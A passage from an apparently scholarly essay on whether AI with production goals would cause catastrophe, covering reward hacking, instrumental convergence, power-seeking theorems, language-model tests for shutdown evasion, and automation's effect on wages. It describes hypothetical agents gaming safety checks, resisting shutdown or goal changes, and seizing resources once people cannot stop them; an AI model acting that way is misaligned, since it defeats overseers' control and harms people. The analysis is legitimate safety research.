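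This reply is strong against an argument about goals that people write by hand. It is weaker against a maximiser, which looks for whatever scores highest instead of producing typical examples, as an image generator does with faces. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune showed that image classifiers could assign high confidence to pictures that no person could recognise.

A learned goal can omit nothing important and still fail at the extremes, as a calculation in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows. A model gives three possible answers with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 per cent. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward gives 60 per cent of its weight to acceptability and 40 per cent to an irrelevant feature, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1, so the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Of the two common answers,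 the better one has the higher reward, and picking answers at their usual rates gives an average acceptability of 0.74. Picking the answer with the highest reward gives the rare third one, which is the worst of the three.

### Limited optimisation and trained models

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot maximises its proxy as far as possible. Their second theorem does not establish when the harm occurs, and in the small case above, a robot that stopped at x = 0 would have done only good. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a very capable agent maximising a fixed goal about outcomes produces catastrophic results unless the goal contains a great deal of information about what its designers want. They also prove that with suitably limited optimisation, even a goal containing very little information can improve on the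 starting point. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

A software agent for an electricity grid illustrates the danger. It earns reward for keeping outages low and for passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent uses its competence to loosen the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then to alter the simulator so that its code still passes.

The amount of information needed is much less certain. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes, but their main theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. They relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but still assume that each group reveals nothing about the rest. Trained models, by contrast, do generalise, though imperfectly. The bound is also very sensitive to its inputs. Suppose a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being able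 to bring about any given outcome, pursuing an arbitrary goal yields a value of about 0.01, and the safety threshold is 0.5. The bound is then only about 2.3 million bits, less than 300 kilobytes. It reaches terabytes only if good outcomes are astronomically rarer than in this example.

Like the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a modest production target does not necessarily limit the resources a system uses. *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, considers a system whose goal is to make exactly 15 widgets, with a score of −(v − 15)² for making v. Its expected score is

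−var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

Ordinary good work brings the second term to zero. The first term is the variance, which measures how much output fluctuates, and the system can always reduce it a little further with spare capacity or control over its suppliers. The system may still have a reason to sacrifice the omitted variables, although each further reduction in variance is smaller than the last.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines when strong optimisation does harm. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the error. If both follow bell curves and G varies more than the error, raising M without limit also raises G without limit, which the paper calls the benign case. For example, when the two are independent and G has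 twice the variance of the error, G gets about two-thirds of the increase in M.

The outcome changes if the error is occasionally enormous, as happens with people's incomes but not their heights. A very high M then usually comes from a huge error. In one case that Majka and El-Mhamdi construct, huge errors tend to occur when G is low, and pushing M up drives G towards its minimum. Competition for resources creates this link between huge errors and low G, because taking the farms' water raises the factory's output and cuts the food supply.

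In experiments on trained models, optimising an imperfect goal has sometimes failed to improve results on the real goal and sometimes made them worse. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising a model against an imperfect learned reward can eventually lower its score on a stronger reward model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained legal reasoning models with a proxy that rewarded surface features of their answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. The true reward may have held steady because the surface features did not compete with correctness in the way that the factory competes with the farms. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise finds that such failures rarely look like total collapse, and that the model more often learns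 to look good to whoever is evaluating it.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, explain why a trained model does not exactly maximise its reward. Limits on model size, data and computing power each leave a gap between the objective and what the model learns. For instance, a model that has seen insects only on leaves may fail to recognise one elsewhere. They argue that nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation will become harmful, so they call for a limit on optimising general-purpose AI. They also make the stronger claim that severe failure is plausibly the default. That claim depends on how large and frequent the extreme errors are, and the benign cases show that it need not hold.

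Developers often stop training early and freeze a model's parameters before releasing it. The frozen model no longer explicitly optimises anything, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a model is safe. A production goal would ruin the farms only if the released system kept pursuing output in situations its training never covered.

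## Whether a production goal gives a system reason to take resources and resist change

Suppose that a system's only goal is to make as many bottles as possible in the next 1,000 days, and that its plant makes 100 a day. If nobody interferes, it will make 100,000. Building a second plant of the same size would reduce its output by 5,000 bottles, because it would use money and materials needed for production. The new plant would make up for this in 50 days and add 95,000 bottles overall. The system therefore has a reason to build it, and perhaps a third and a fourth, and to get the land, energy and money they require, although none of these is part of its goal.

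Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the owners will switch the system off tomorrow. This lowers its expected output by about 10,000 bottles, so preventing the shutdown raises its score if doing so reduces output by less than that. The system has the same reason to prevent the owners from giving it a new goal, such as making jars, because it would then make no more bottles.

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that this reasoning holds for AI systems with very different goals. Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence is the best known. The philosopher Gallow recounts in *Instrumental Divergence* that both expected an intelligent system to seek survival, resources and self-improvement, and to keep its present desires.

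The claim that nearly every possible goal gives a system reason to take resources and resist change is hard to establish because it covers so many goals. The byproduct argument needs the claim only for production goals, which depend on resources about as directly as any goal could. Even so, a system has reason to take extra resources only if it can use them, has enough time left to benefit from them, and would gain more production than it gives up to get them. A bottle maximiser would also have a reason to help its owners switch it off if they planned to replace it at once with a machine that made twice as many bottles.

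### Keeping the goal

Bostrom argued in 2003 that a rational system keeps its top goal. The argument works because the system judges a change to that goal by the goal it has before the change. A paperclip maximiser would therefore have reason to avoid becoming a paperclip minimiser, as Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. On their view, an agent is irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, but an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing in this way. They may be right about what "rational" means, but this makes little difference to a maximiser, which would block a change to its goal in advance. Their argument matters more for systems that are only loosely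 goal-directed, which might give up a goal without resisting.

### A small decision tree

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) sets out to prove a form of instrumental convergence without assuming a particular goal. It uses Markov decision processes, in which a system moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward over time. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. When γ is close to 1, later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

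A simplified version of their main example shows how the result works. At the start, the system has two choices.

- It can let its owners switch it off. It then stays in the state Off for ever.
- It can keep running. It then enters the state On, from which it can settle permanently in Bottles or in Jars.

If the system is very patient, only the reward in its final state matters. Suppose that the rewards for Off, Bottles and Jars are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Off has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so staying on is best in the other four. If staying on left 99 final states open instead of two, shutdown would be best in only one case in 100. A completely impatient system considers only the next state, Off or On. Each is equally likely to have the higher reward, so the bias against shutdown disappears.

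The general theorem applies when the options that follow one choice include a copy, identical except for its labels, of the options that follow another. In the tree, for example, settling in Bottles is a copy of staying in Off. Most reward functions then favour the choice with more options. "Most" here means that if you take any reward function and list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, at least as many of these reassignments favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Each reassignment counts equally, however unlikely a developer is to choose it, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a note that some may be likelier than others in practice.

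They also define power, as the average ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the present state s, V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the system can collect starting there, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out a reward the system can no longer affect, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and On has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

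More power in this sense is not always better. In one of the paper's examples, a choice that leads to a power of 3/4 instead of 2/3 is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

Turner and colleagues conclude that patient, optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They only conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at others' expense. Their theorems assume a finite world that the agent can observe completely, and they assume the agent is optimal, which trained systems rarely are. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality and shows that similar tendencies hold for a wide range of decision procedures that can be directed at different outcomes by changing a parameter.

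### Thorstad's five challenges

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against these theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which raises five challenges. The first, "premise shifting", is that the theorems support a different claim from the one the argument for catastrophe needs. They show that agents tend to keep their options open or avoid shutdown, but not that agents will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. An agent can seek power in Turner's sense, the ability to achieve its goals, in order to benefit people or save the whales.

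Thorstad calls the second challenge the wise fool problem. The agents in these arguments are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, but in the models they use a simple form of reinforcement learning that captures only part of human thought, and they cannot consider reasons against what they are doing. The third challenge, designer neutrality, is that counting every assignment of rewards ignores the people who choose them.

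Thorstad's fourth challenge is that a serious threat must be hard to fix. In his example, developers replace the single Off state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent can count sheep but which it can never leave. If the network is big enough, most reward functions, in Turner's sense of "most", favour entering it. Then either developers can make dangerous agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, in which case the number of states is also a poor guide to what the agent would do about shutdown.

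The fifth challenge is that the modelled agents lack moral understanding or motivation. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her across, or could rob, insult or murder her. Most ways of reassigning values among these actions would favour something worse than helping, but that doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

These are good objections to inferring behaviour from a count of reward functions, but they weaken premise 2 much less, because a production goal is not a random goal. A bottle maximiser would avoid Dreamland, however many states it contains, because nobody makes bottles there, and it would avoid shutdown for the same reason.

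Thorstad also discusses an older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), that fits a production goal better. The model divides the universe into regions, and the system adds up the value it places on the state of each one. If the system is indifferent to a region, can get more resources out of it than it puts in, and could use the surplus to gain value elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. If the system cares about the region by at most an amount c, the result still holds when the gain elsewhere exceeds c. For example, a system that would give up at most 1,000 bottles to leave a valley as it is would strip the valley if the resources let it make 1,001 more bottles elsewhere.

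Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it with grinding coffee beans every morning without much thought for their welfare. Designers could give a large weight to the region where people live, and resources would then flow into it. But the unsurprising result is enough for the byproduct argument, because under premise 1 the goal leaves people out. The objection is then a reason to doubt premise 5, the claim that people would build a system with such a goal.

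In one of Thorstad's proposed fixes, the system estimates the probability that people would judge an action non-catastrophic and multiplies the action's value by it. This could fail with a production goal, because the system would still choose a plan with a 1 per cent chance of being judged non-catastrophic if that plan made more than 100 times as many bottles as a safe one. Thorstad's other version, in which the system ignores every action below a set probability, avoids this problem but still depends on an accurate estimate.

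### Random goals and near-absolute power

Gallow tests instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. A bias towards one of n options means only that the probability of Sia choosing it is higher than 1/n. Gallow finds three such biases, towards leaving less to chance, keeping the same desires, and having more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. This confirms Bostrom's view of goal preservation, but not most of the other goals Bostrom lists.

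Gallow also argues that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. If we don't know what a superintelligent system desires, we don't know what it would count as a drawback either, so we can't assume that it would face fewer drawbacks than people do.

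Tarsney's paper is a partial reply to Gallow and Thorstad. It also draws the agent's goals at random, and shows that power, under several formal definitions, is useful for most of them. But often nobody can rank the agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, a steelworks and a television station each make possible some things that the other does not. This problem shrinks as an agent approaches absolute power, because it can then bring about almost any outcome. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts most about the single dominant system in the first version of the byproduct argument. Tarsney defends only the premise of instrumental convergence, and is unsure how much weight the whole argument for catastrophe deserves.

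Knowing the goal removes much of this uncertainty. A bottle maximiser would choose the steelworks or the television station, whichever led to more bottles, and anyone who knew the facts could predict which. The downside of using a resource is also known, because the maximiser would count it in lost bottles. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument requires an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For a maximiser, an action promotes the goal if it raises expected output.

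### Useful, worth taking, and worth taking entirely

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence is strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even if certain of getting away with it, and hardly anybody seeks permanent control of the whole world. So these are three separate claims: that resources are useful for a goal, that they are worth taking from other people, and that it is worth taking all of them.

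The usefulness of resources is easy to establish for a production goal. Whether the system should take them from people depends on the alternatives. Suppose that the bottle plant, which will make 100,000 bottles, could make 20,000 more with a neighbouring farm's water. Buying the water would cost 8,000 bottles, for a total of 112,000. Seizing it would cost only 1,000, but there is a 30 per cent chance that people would respond by closing the plant before it made anything. The expected total is then

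0.7 × 120,000 − 1,000 = 83,000

so the system buys the water. If the chance of closure were 1 per cent, seizing it would yield 117,800, and the system would take it. The break-even point is a chance of about 6 per cent. A maximiser with a production goal might thus behave like an honest customer for as long as people were able to stop it, and its record up to then would say little about what it would do afterwards.

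Grace argues that taking over the universe would in principle help with nearly any goal, but would take enormous resources and effort. A very capable system would need less of both than a person would, but how much less is an empirical question, as Grace says, and no theorem about incentives settles it. In Grace's example, AI systems try to maximise Amazon's market share, mostly within the law. People might buy far too much from Amazon, but killing everybody would never be the best strategy.

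The claim that taking everything is worthwhile requires further assumptions. The last farm may add only a handful of bottles, but a strict maximiser would still take it unless doing so reduced production elsewhere by at least as much. A system with even a little concern for something else may stop much earlier. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result implies that a small concern protects people only while the gain from stripping their region is also small.

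Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably be somewhat misaligned, but argues that the misalignment would have to be severe for them to disempower humanity. A system might give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm. A pure production maximiser would do both, but Thorstad knows of no real system that comes close. In one experiment, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests, but it was a very simple system. Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and to say whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave suitable moral reasons. This shows that a model can fill in what a crude instruction leaves out,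 but an answer in a conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act over months with real resources.

### Deadlines and limited tasks

The calculation for the bottle plant changes if little time remains. The second plant takes 50 days to repay its cost, so a system with only 30 days left has no reason to build it. Discounting can have a similar effect. If each day's delay reduces a bottle's value by 10 per cent, the second plant's entire future output is worth 900 bottles now, less than the 5,000 it costs. If the reduction is 1 per cent a day, the output is worth 9,900 bottles, and the system builds the plant.

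Grace argues that only long-term goals give a system reason to alter the world drastically. A person who mainly cares about winning a timed chess game should not spend that time gathering resources to improve their chess. People often plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead, so businesses may have little reason to train systems with very distant goals. It is unclear whether training on short tasks would produce such goals by accident.

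This is a strong point against the idea that almost any AI system would try to take over the world. It applies less to production goals, because factories and power stations repay their cost within years, and an order to make "as many as possible" usually has no end date. As systems become more capable, expansion also becomes worthwhile over shorter horizons. If the plant had to give up only 500 bottles of output to build a second plant like itself, instead of 5,000, it would break even in five days. In the version with many competing firms, a company can also outlast any number of AI systems with short horizons.

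A limited target also weakens the incentive but may not remove it, because a maximiser can always make success slightly more certain, as in the mathematics problem. A deadline or a penalty for using resources weakens it more. In Gallow's example, Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Developing new technology or hoarding resources would be irrational because it would only delay the milk. Or suppose that a system scores 1 for finishing a task and loses 0.01 for each extra power station it uses. A station that raises the chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds only 0.009 to the expected score, which is less than the penalty, so the system does not use it.

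### Tests on language models

In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that test whether language models pursue instrumental goals. The tasks fall into six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. In one task, which comes close to a production goal, the model manages three people on a five-day project and must maximise productivity. One team member falls ill on the first day, and the model must write a progress report for a boss who may replace it if the project looks likely to fail.

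Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave these tasks to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, saved at successive points in its training. RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains a model on mathematics, coding and other problems whose answers a program can check. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs of the instrumental behaviour in question. The instrumental rate is the share of responses that scored at least 0.5.

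| Stage of training | Instrumental rate |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from preferences between answers | 38.2% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose early in RLVR, then fell below where it began. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, it fell from 35.5 per cent before preference training to 22.4 per cent at the end. This is evidence that more reinforcement learning does not always make a model behave more instrumentally.

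The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. In the smaller model, the rate fell from 19 tasks out of 76 to nine, but the average score fell less steeply, from 0.30 to 0.22. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69 per cent of responses on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues add that the final model might merely be less likely to express such reasoning, and that language models in other research have produced reasoning that resists shutdown.

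The test measures what a model writes in response to a scenario and gives it no resources to take. The training also gave the model little reason to seek them, because a correct proof earns the same reward however much land or money the model controls. A fairer test of premise 2 would train models on long business tasks in which buying more equipment raises the score, then observe whether they take what belongs to others when they can easily do so.

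## Whether automation would leave people without a livelihood

A company that paid for everything it used and broke no laws could still help destroy people's livelihoods if its machines made their work worth less than the food and shelter they need. This is the income half of premise 3, which holds only if wages fall below what people can live on and income from property and public payments doesn't make up the difference.

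### What sets a wage

Suppose a bakery makes 160 loaves a day with two bakers and would make 200 with a third. If each loaf brings in £2 after the cost of ingredients, the third baker adds £80 a day, so the owner will hire one for £70 but not for £90. When employers compete for workers, wages tend towards what an extra worker adds, which economists call the marginal product of labour, regardless of how badly the worker needs the money.

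Automating most of a job can make an hour of the worker's time more valuable. Suppose a weaver spends ten minutes on each yard of cloth, nine weaving it and one mending broken threads. The weaver makes 6 yards an hour and, at 10p a yard, earns 60p. If a power loom takes over the weaving, the weaver only has to mend threads and can keep up with 60 yards an hour. Even if competition cuts the price to 2p a yard, an hour's cloth sells for £1.20, which leaves 90p for the weaver after 30p for the looms. An hour of the weaver's time is now worth 50% more, even though the loom does nine-tenths of the job, because the mending still needs a person.

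Something like this has happened across whole economies. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) points out that the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, and suggests that people kept inventing new tasks for one another. But the gains can take most of a working life to reach workers. The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites Engels' pause, the period from about 1790 to 1830 when British wages stagnated although output per worker rose quickly.

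Now suppose that another machine can mend the threads for 0.5p a yard. No mill will pay a person more than 30p for an hour of mending, half of what weavers earned before the power loom. If the machine's cost falls to 0.1p a yard, the limit is 6p an hour. In the past, a weaver in this position could eventually look for other work that only people could do, but under full automation there is no such work.

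### When machines can do every task

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) work out what would happen to wages as machines approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can perform every task that people can. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, while machines can do those below a limit that rises over time. The tasks are complements, so more of one is worth little without more of the others, just as a car factory gains little from extra doors without extra engines.

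Let Φ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of machinery, L the amount of labour and A the general level of productivity. For one moderate degree of complementarity, and as long as labour is scarcer than machinery, their formula for output reduces to

Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

Take one worker, machinery that could do the work of ten people, and A = 1. The formula and the matching one for wages then give these figures:

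| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| All | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

At first the wage rises, because workers can concentrate on the tasks that limit production. It peaks when machines can do about 70 per cent of tasks. After that, each newly automated task crowds workers into fewer tasks, and the wage falls while output continues to grow. Once machines can do about 91 per cent of tasks, a worker earns no more than a machine of the same capacity, although 9 per cent of tasks still need a person. If tasks are harder to substitute for one another, the wage falls more suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's own examples, the wage rises until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then falls by about 85 per cent before they reach 91 per cent.

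The table holds the amount of machinery constant. In practice investors would build more machines, which would make labour scarce again and push wages back up, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Suppose some tasks always remain for people, but they make up a smaller fraction of all tasks each year. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages can grow indefinitely if that fraction shrinks by less than 18 per cent a year. Up to 9 per cent, faster automation makes wages grow faster. Above 18 per cent, investment cannot keep up, and wages fall to the cost of using machines for the same work.

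If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse no matter how much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. In the slower case, wages grow a little and then collapse before automation is complete. In the faster case, they collapse after about three years. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves many hard tasks for people. Wages also collapse in this case, but they start to recover in about the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

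The "collapse" is a fall in wages to a little over a third of their starting level. The starting values in the simulations imply a wage of about 1.4, which falls to 0.5 and stays there while the economy grows by 18 per cent a year. On a third of the average wage, most people in a rich country could probably buy enough to eat, though many could not pay their rent or mortgage.

If production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, investors eventually stop adding machines. Korinek and Suh find that wages then collapse in the long run, even if some tasks always remain for people. With the same values as before, the wage settles at 0.14 instead of 0.5. But if machines also take over research, they make every hour of work more productive, and wages can start to rise again. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely but do not combine them in one model.

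A society could also reserve some work for people, such as that of priests and judges. In one simulation, a government that wants the highest possible wage growth starts to slow automation in year 14. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing, but output is eventually only a small fraction of what it could have been.

### A small share of a large income

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more comforting conclusion about wages and a more extreme one about the labour share. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AI systems can do any work given enough computing resources, or "compute", and that compute grows without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. The rest, which may include arts and crafts, is supplementary. Machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, though people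 may work alongside them, and some supplementary work may remain for people alone.

If all work is a bottleneck, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + H)

Q is the amount of compute, H is the amount needed to replace every worker, and A is what one unit of compute produces. A person whose work h units of compute could replace earns A × h. Employers won't pay more, because compute could do the work for that price, and competition among them prevents them from paying less. People in supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than the compute needed to replace them would cost, because otherwise employers would automate that work too.

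Suppose 100 people each produce 2 units a day without AI, and one unit of compute, which produces 3 a day, can replace any of them. With 100 units of compute, output is 600 a day, and wages are 300, or half. With 9,900 units of compute, output is 30,000, and wages are still 300. Each worker earns 3 a day instead of 2, although wages have fallen from 100 per cent of output to 1 per cent.

Workers are not necessarily getting poorer when the labour share falls, but most income is going to somebody else, which matters for influence and tax revenue. In Restrepo's model, the share falls towards zero as computing power grows. A human brain can perform an estimated 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, while the world's computers can already perform about 10²¹ and might one day reach 10⁵⁴. When Restrepo adds AI systems that do scientific research, wages in the model keep rising with scientific knowledge,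 even as the labour share disappears.

Restrepo also proves that total wages cannot end up lower than in an economy without any AI. Some workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before. A competitive economy moves workers to where they produce most, so if they work outside the zone, they must earn at least as much there. But this proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If production in the zone also needs land, workers there would have to compete for it with the AI economy. Restrepo replies that AI would help increase the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, wages and rents together would still rise. However, that gain could go to landowners rather than tenants.

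Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's paper, consider the benefit to workers much less certain. The world has already automated a great deal, so the change from partial to full automation is what matters to today's workers. In the table above, the wage in the last row is no lower than in the first, as Restrepo's theorem requires, but it is far below the wage at 70 per cent. Thompson and colleagues add that wages have historically fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of people's jobs.

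The theorem also concerns total wages, so it does not guarantee the wages of any particular person or group. Restrepo finds that if a shortage of compute holds automation back, each group's wages change gradually. If automation is instead limited by how quickly developers work out how to automate tasks, a group's wages drop suddenly when machines take over its last task.

### Comparative advantage

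A common answer to fears about automation is that people will have work even if machines are better at everything. It rests on an argument that the economist David Ricardo made about trade in 1817. In Ricardo's example, England needs 100 men for a year to make a certain amount of cloth, and 120 to make a certain amount of wine. Portugal needs only 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. If each country makes both goods for itself, England uses 220 men and Portugal 170. If England makes all the cloth and Portugal all the wine, and they trade, England uses 200 and Portugal 160. Both gain, although Portugal is better at making both goods. England has a comparative advantage in cloth because it gives up less wine to make cloth than Portugal does.

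Smith applies this to AI. Suppose that an AI using a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI is five times as productive a doctor, but using it as one would give up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medical care, so the human should see the patient. Smith adds that cheaper compute would not change this, since a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for it. The argument depends on compute being limited and on human work not using any.

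Smith is right that people can be worse than machines at everything and still be worth employing, but his argument does not establish what they would earn. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman replied to Smith in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, arguing that the theory of comparative advantage relies on simplifying assumptions that do not hold in circumstances so different from those it was made for.

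Restrepo points out that in Ricardo's example each country makes only one of the goods. If Portugal were large enough, it would make both, and its own costs would set their prices everywhere. An AI economy would be like that larger Portugal, so people could earn no more than it would cost to have machines do the same work. Smith and Restrepo also disagree about the value of compute. Smith expects it to rise without limit as society gets richer, whereas in Restrepo's basic model it falls towards a fixed level as compute becomes more plentiful. If the most valuable remaining use of the compute in Smith's example were worth $500 an hour instead of $2,000, the human doctor, who does a fifth as much work as the AI, could charge at most $100 an hour.

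### When people and machines need the same land

Suppose that a woman working alone produces 1 unit a day, but automated firms will pay her 2 units for a day's work. Trade doubles her income, as Ricardo's theory would suggest. She rents the plot of land that feeds her. The firms then offer her landlord 5 units a day for the plot, to cover it with solar panels. She would have to pay 5 units a day to keep it but earns only 2, so she can't afford to eat, even though she has a comparative advantage, a job and gains from trade.

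Yudkowsky makes this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He accepts Ricardo's law, and illustrates it with two countries that both save labour by trading hot dogs for buns. But he points out that the arithmetic assumes the workers will go on existing, whatever it costs to support them. He argues that the law didn't lead European settlers to trade peacefully with Native Americans and leave them their land: "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived ..." The settlers mostly took the land by force, though, so the example has as much to do with power as with wages.

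Smith largely agrees about the danger. He warns that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or even food. Something similar has happened on a smaller scale. In India in the late 1800s, growing crops for sale elsewhere probably worsened a famine that killed millions. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he recommended laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

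Smith doubts that governments would let people starve, and is not sure they would even need to step in. Chip production, rather than energy, may limit AI. The cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law. If the difficulty of making chips limits computing power, more farmland or electricity would add little of it, and machines would have less reason to outbid people for either.

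Better farming would also help. If the woman could feed herself from a third of the plot, she would need to pay only about 1.7 units a day, which her wages would cover. They would cover up to two-fifths of the plot. People's livelihoods therefore depend on whether the rent of land rises faster than the amount of land each person needs falls, and comparative advantage has no bearing on that.

The outcome also depends on whether she owns the plot. If she does, she can rent it out for 5 units, earn 2 by working and spend 5 on food grown on a similar plot elsewhere. That leaves her 2 units, so she is better off at the same prices that would starve her if she were a tenant.

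### The comparison with horses

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could pull as well as ever, and they presumably had a comparative advantage in something. According to Smith, feed became cheaper, but horses also took up people's time and city land for stables, and both became worth more in other uses once there were cars and lorries. Owners bred fewer horses and sent many to slaughter.

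The comparison shows that being able to do useful work does not guarantee a living. But people are very unlike horses in other ways. A horse owned nothing, so it lived only as long as its owner wanted to keep it. People own houses, savings and shares in companies. They can also learn new trades and vote for governments that tax machines or protect farmland.

These differences protect people only to the extent that they have property or political power. The victims of the Indian famines lived under a legal system that recognised property, but many had no land, and none could vote out the colonial government.

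### Living on property

In the example with 9,900 units of compute, the owners of the compute receive 29,700 of the 30,000 units of daily output. If the 100 workers owned the compute in equal shares, each would receive 297 units a day on top of a wage of 3, so losing the wage would hardly matter. Fast growth would also help people with small savings. A holding of £1,000 that grew by 18 per cent a year, the rate in Korinek and Suh's simulations, would be worth about £27,000 after 20 years. Whether that would be enough to live on would depend on how much rents and food prices had risen.

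On this view, people could become rentiers who do little work and live well on what their property earns. The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputes this in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025). Millidge accepts that such a future is possible if AI takes over the economy slowly, and that it is perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view. But Millidge denies that owning capital would be enough to keep humanity in charge.

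The most immediate problem is that many people own very little. According to Federal Reserve data, the poorer half of American households hold about 1 per cent of the shares that households own. High returns on capital would not replace their wages unless somebody first gave them some.

Owners may also lose practical control. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run. The owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, which it could use to sign contracts and dispose of the company's assets. Every company would have an identifiable person behind it, which would help courts assign liability. But Arbel and colleagues expect that people will often be unable to control AI agents perfectly. An owner who does not understand the manager's decisions might receive dividends for years, but could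 do little if the manager found reasons to stop paying them.

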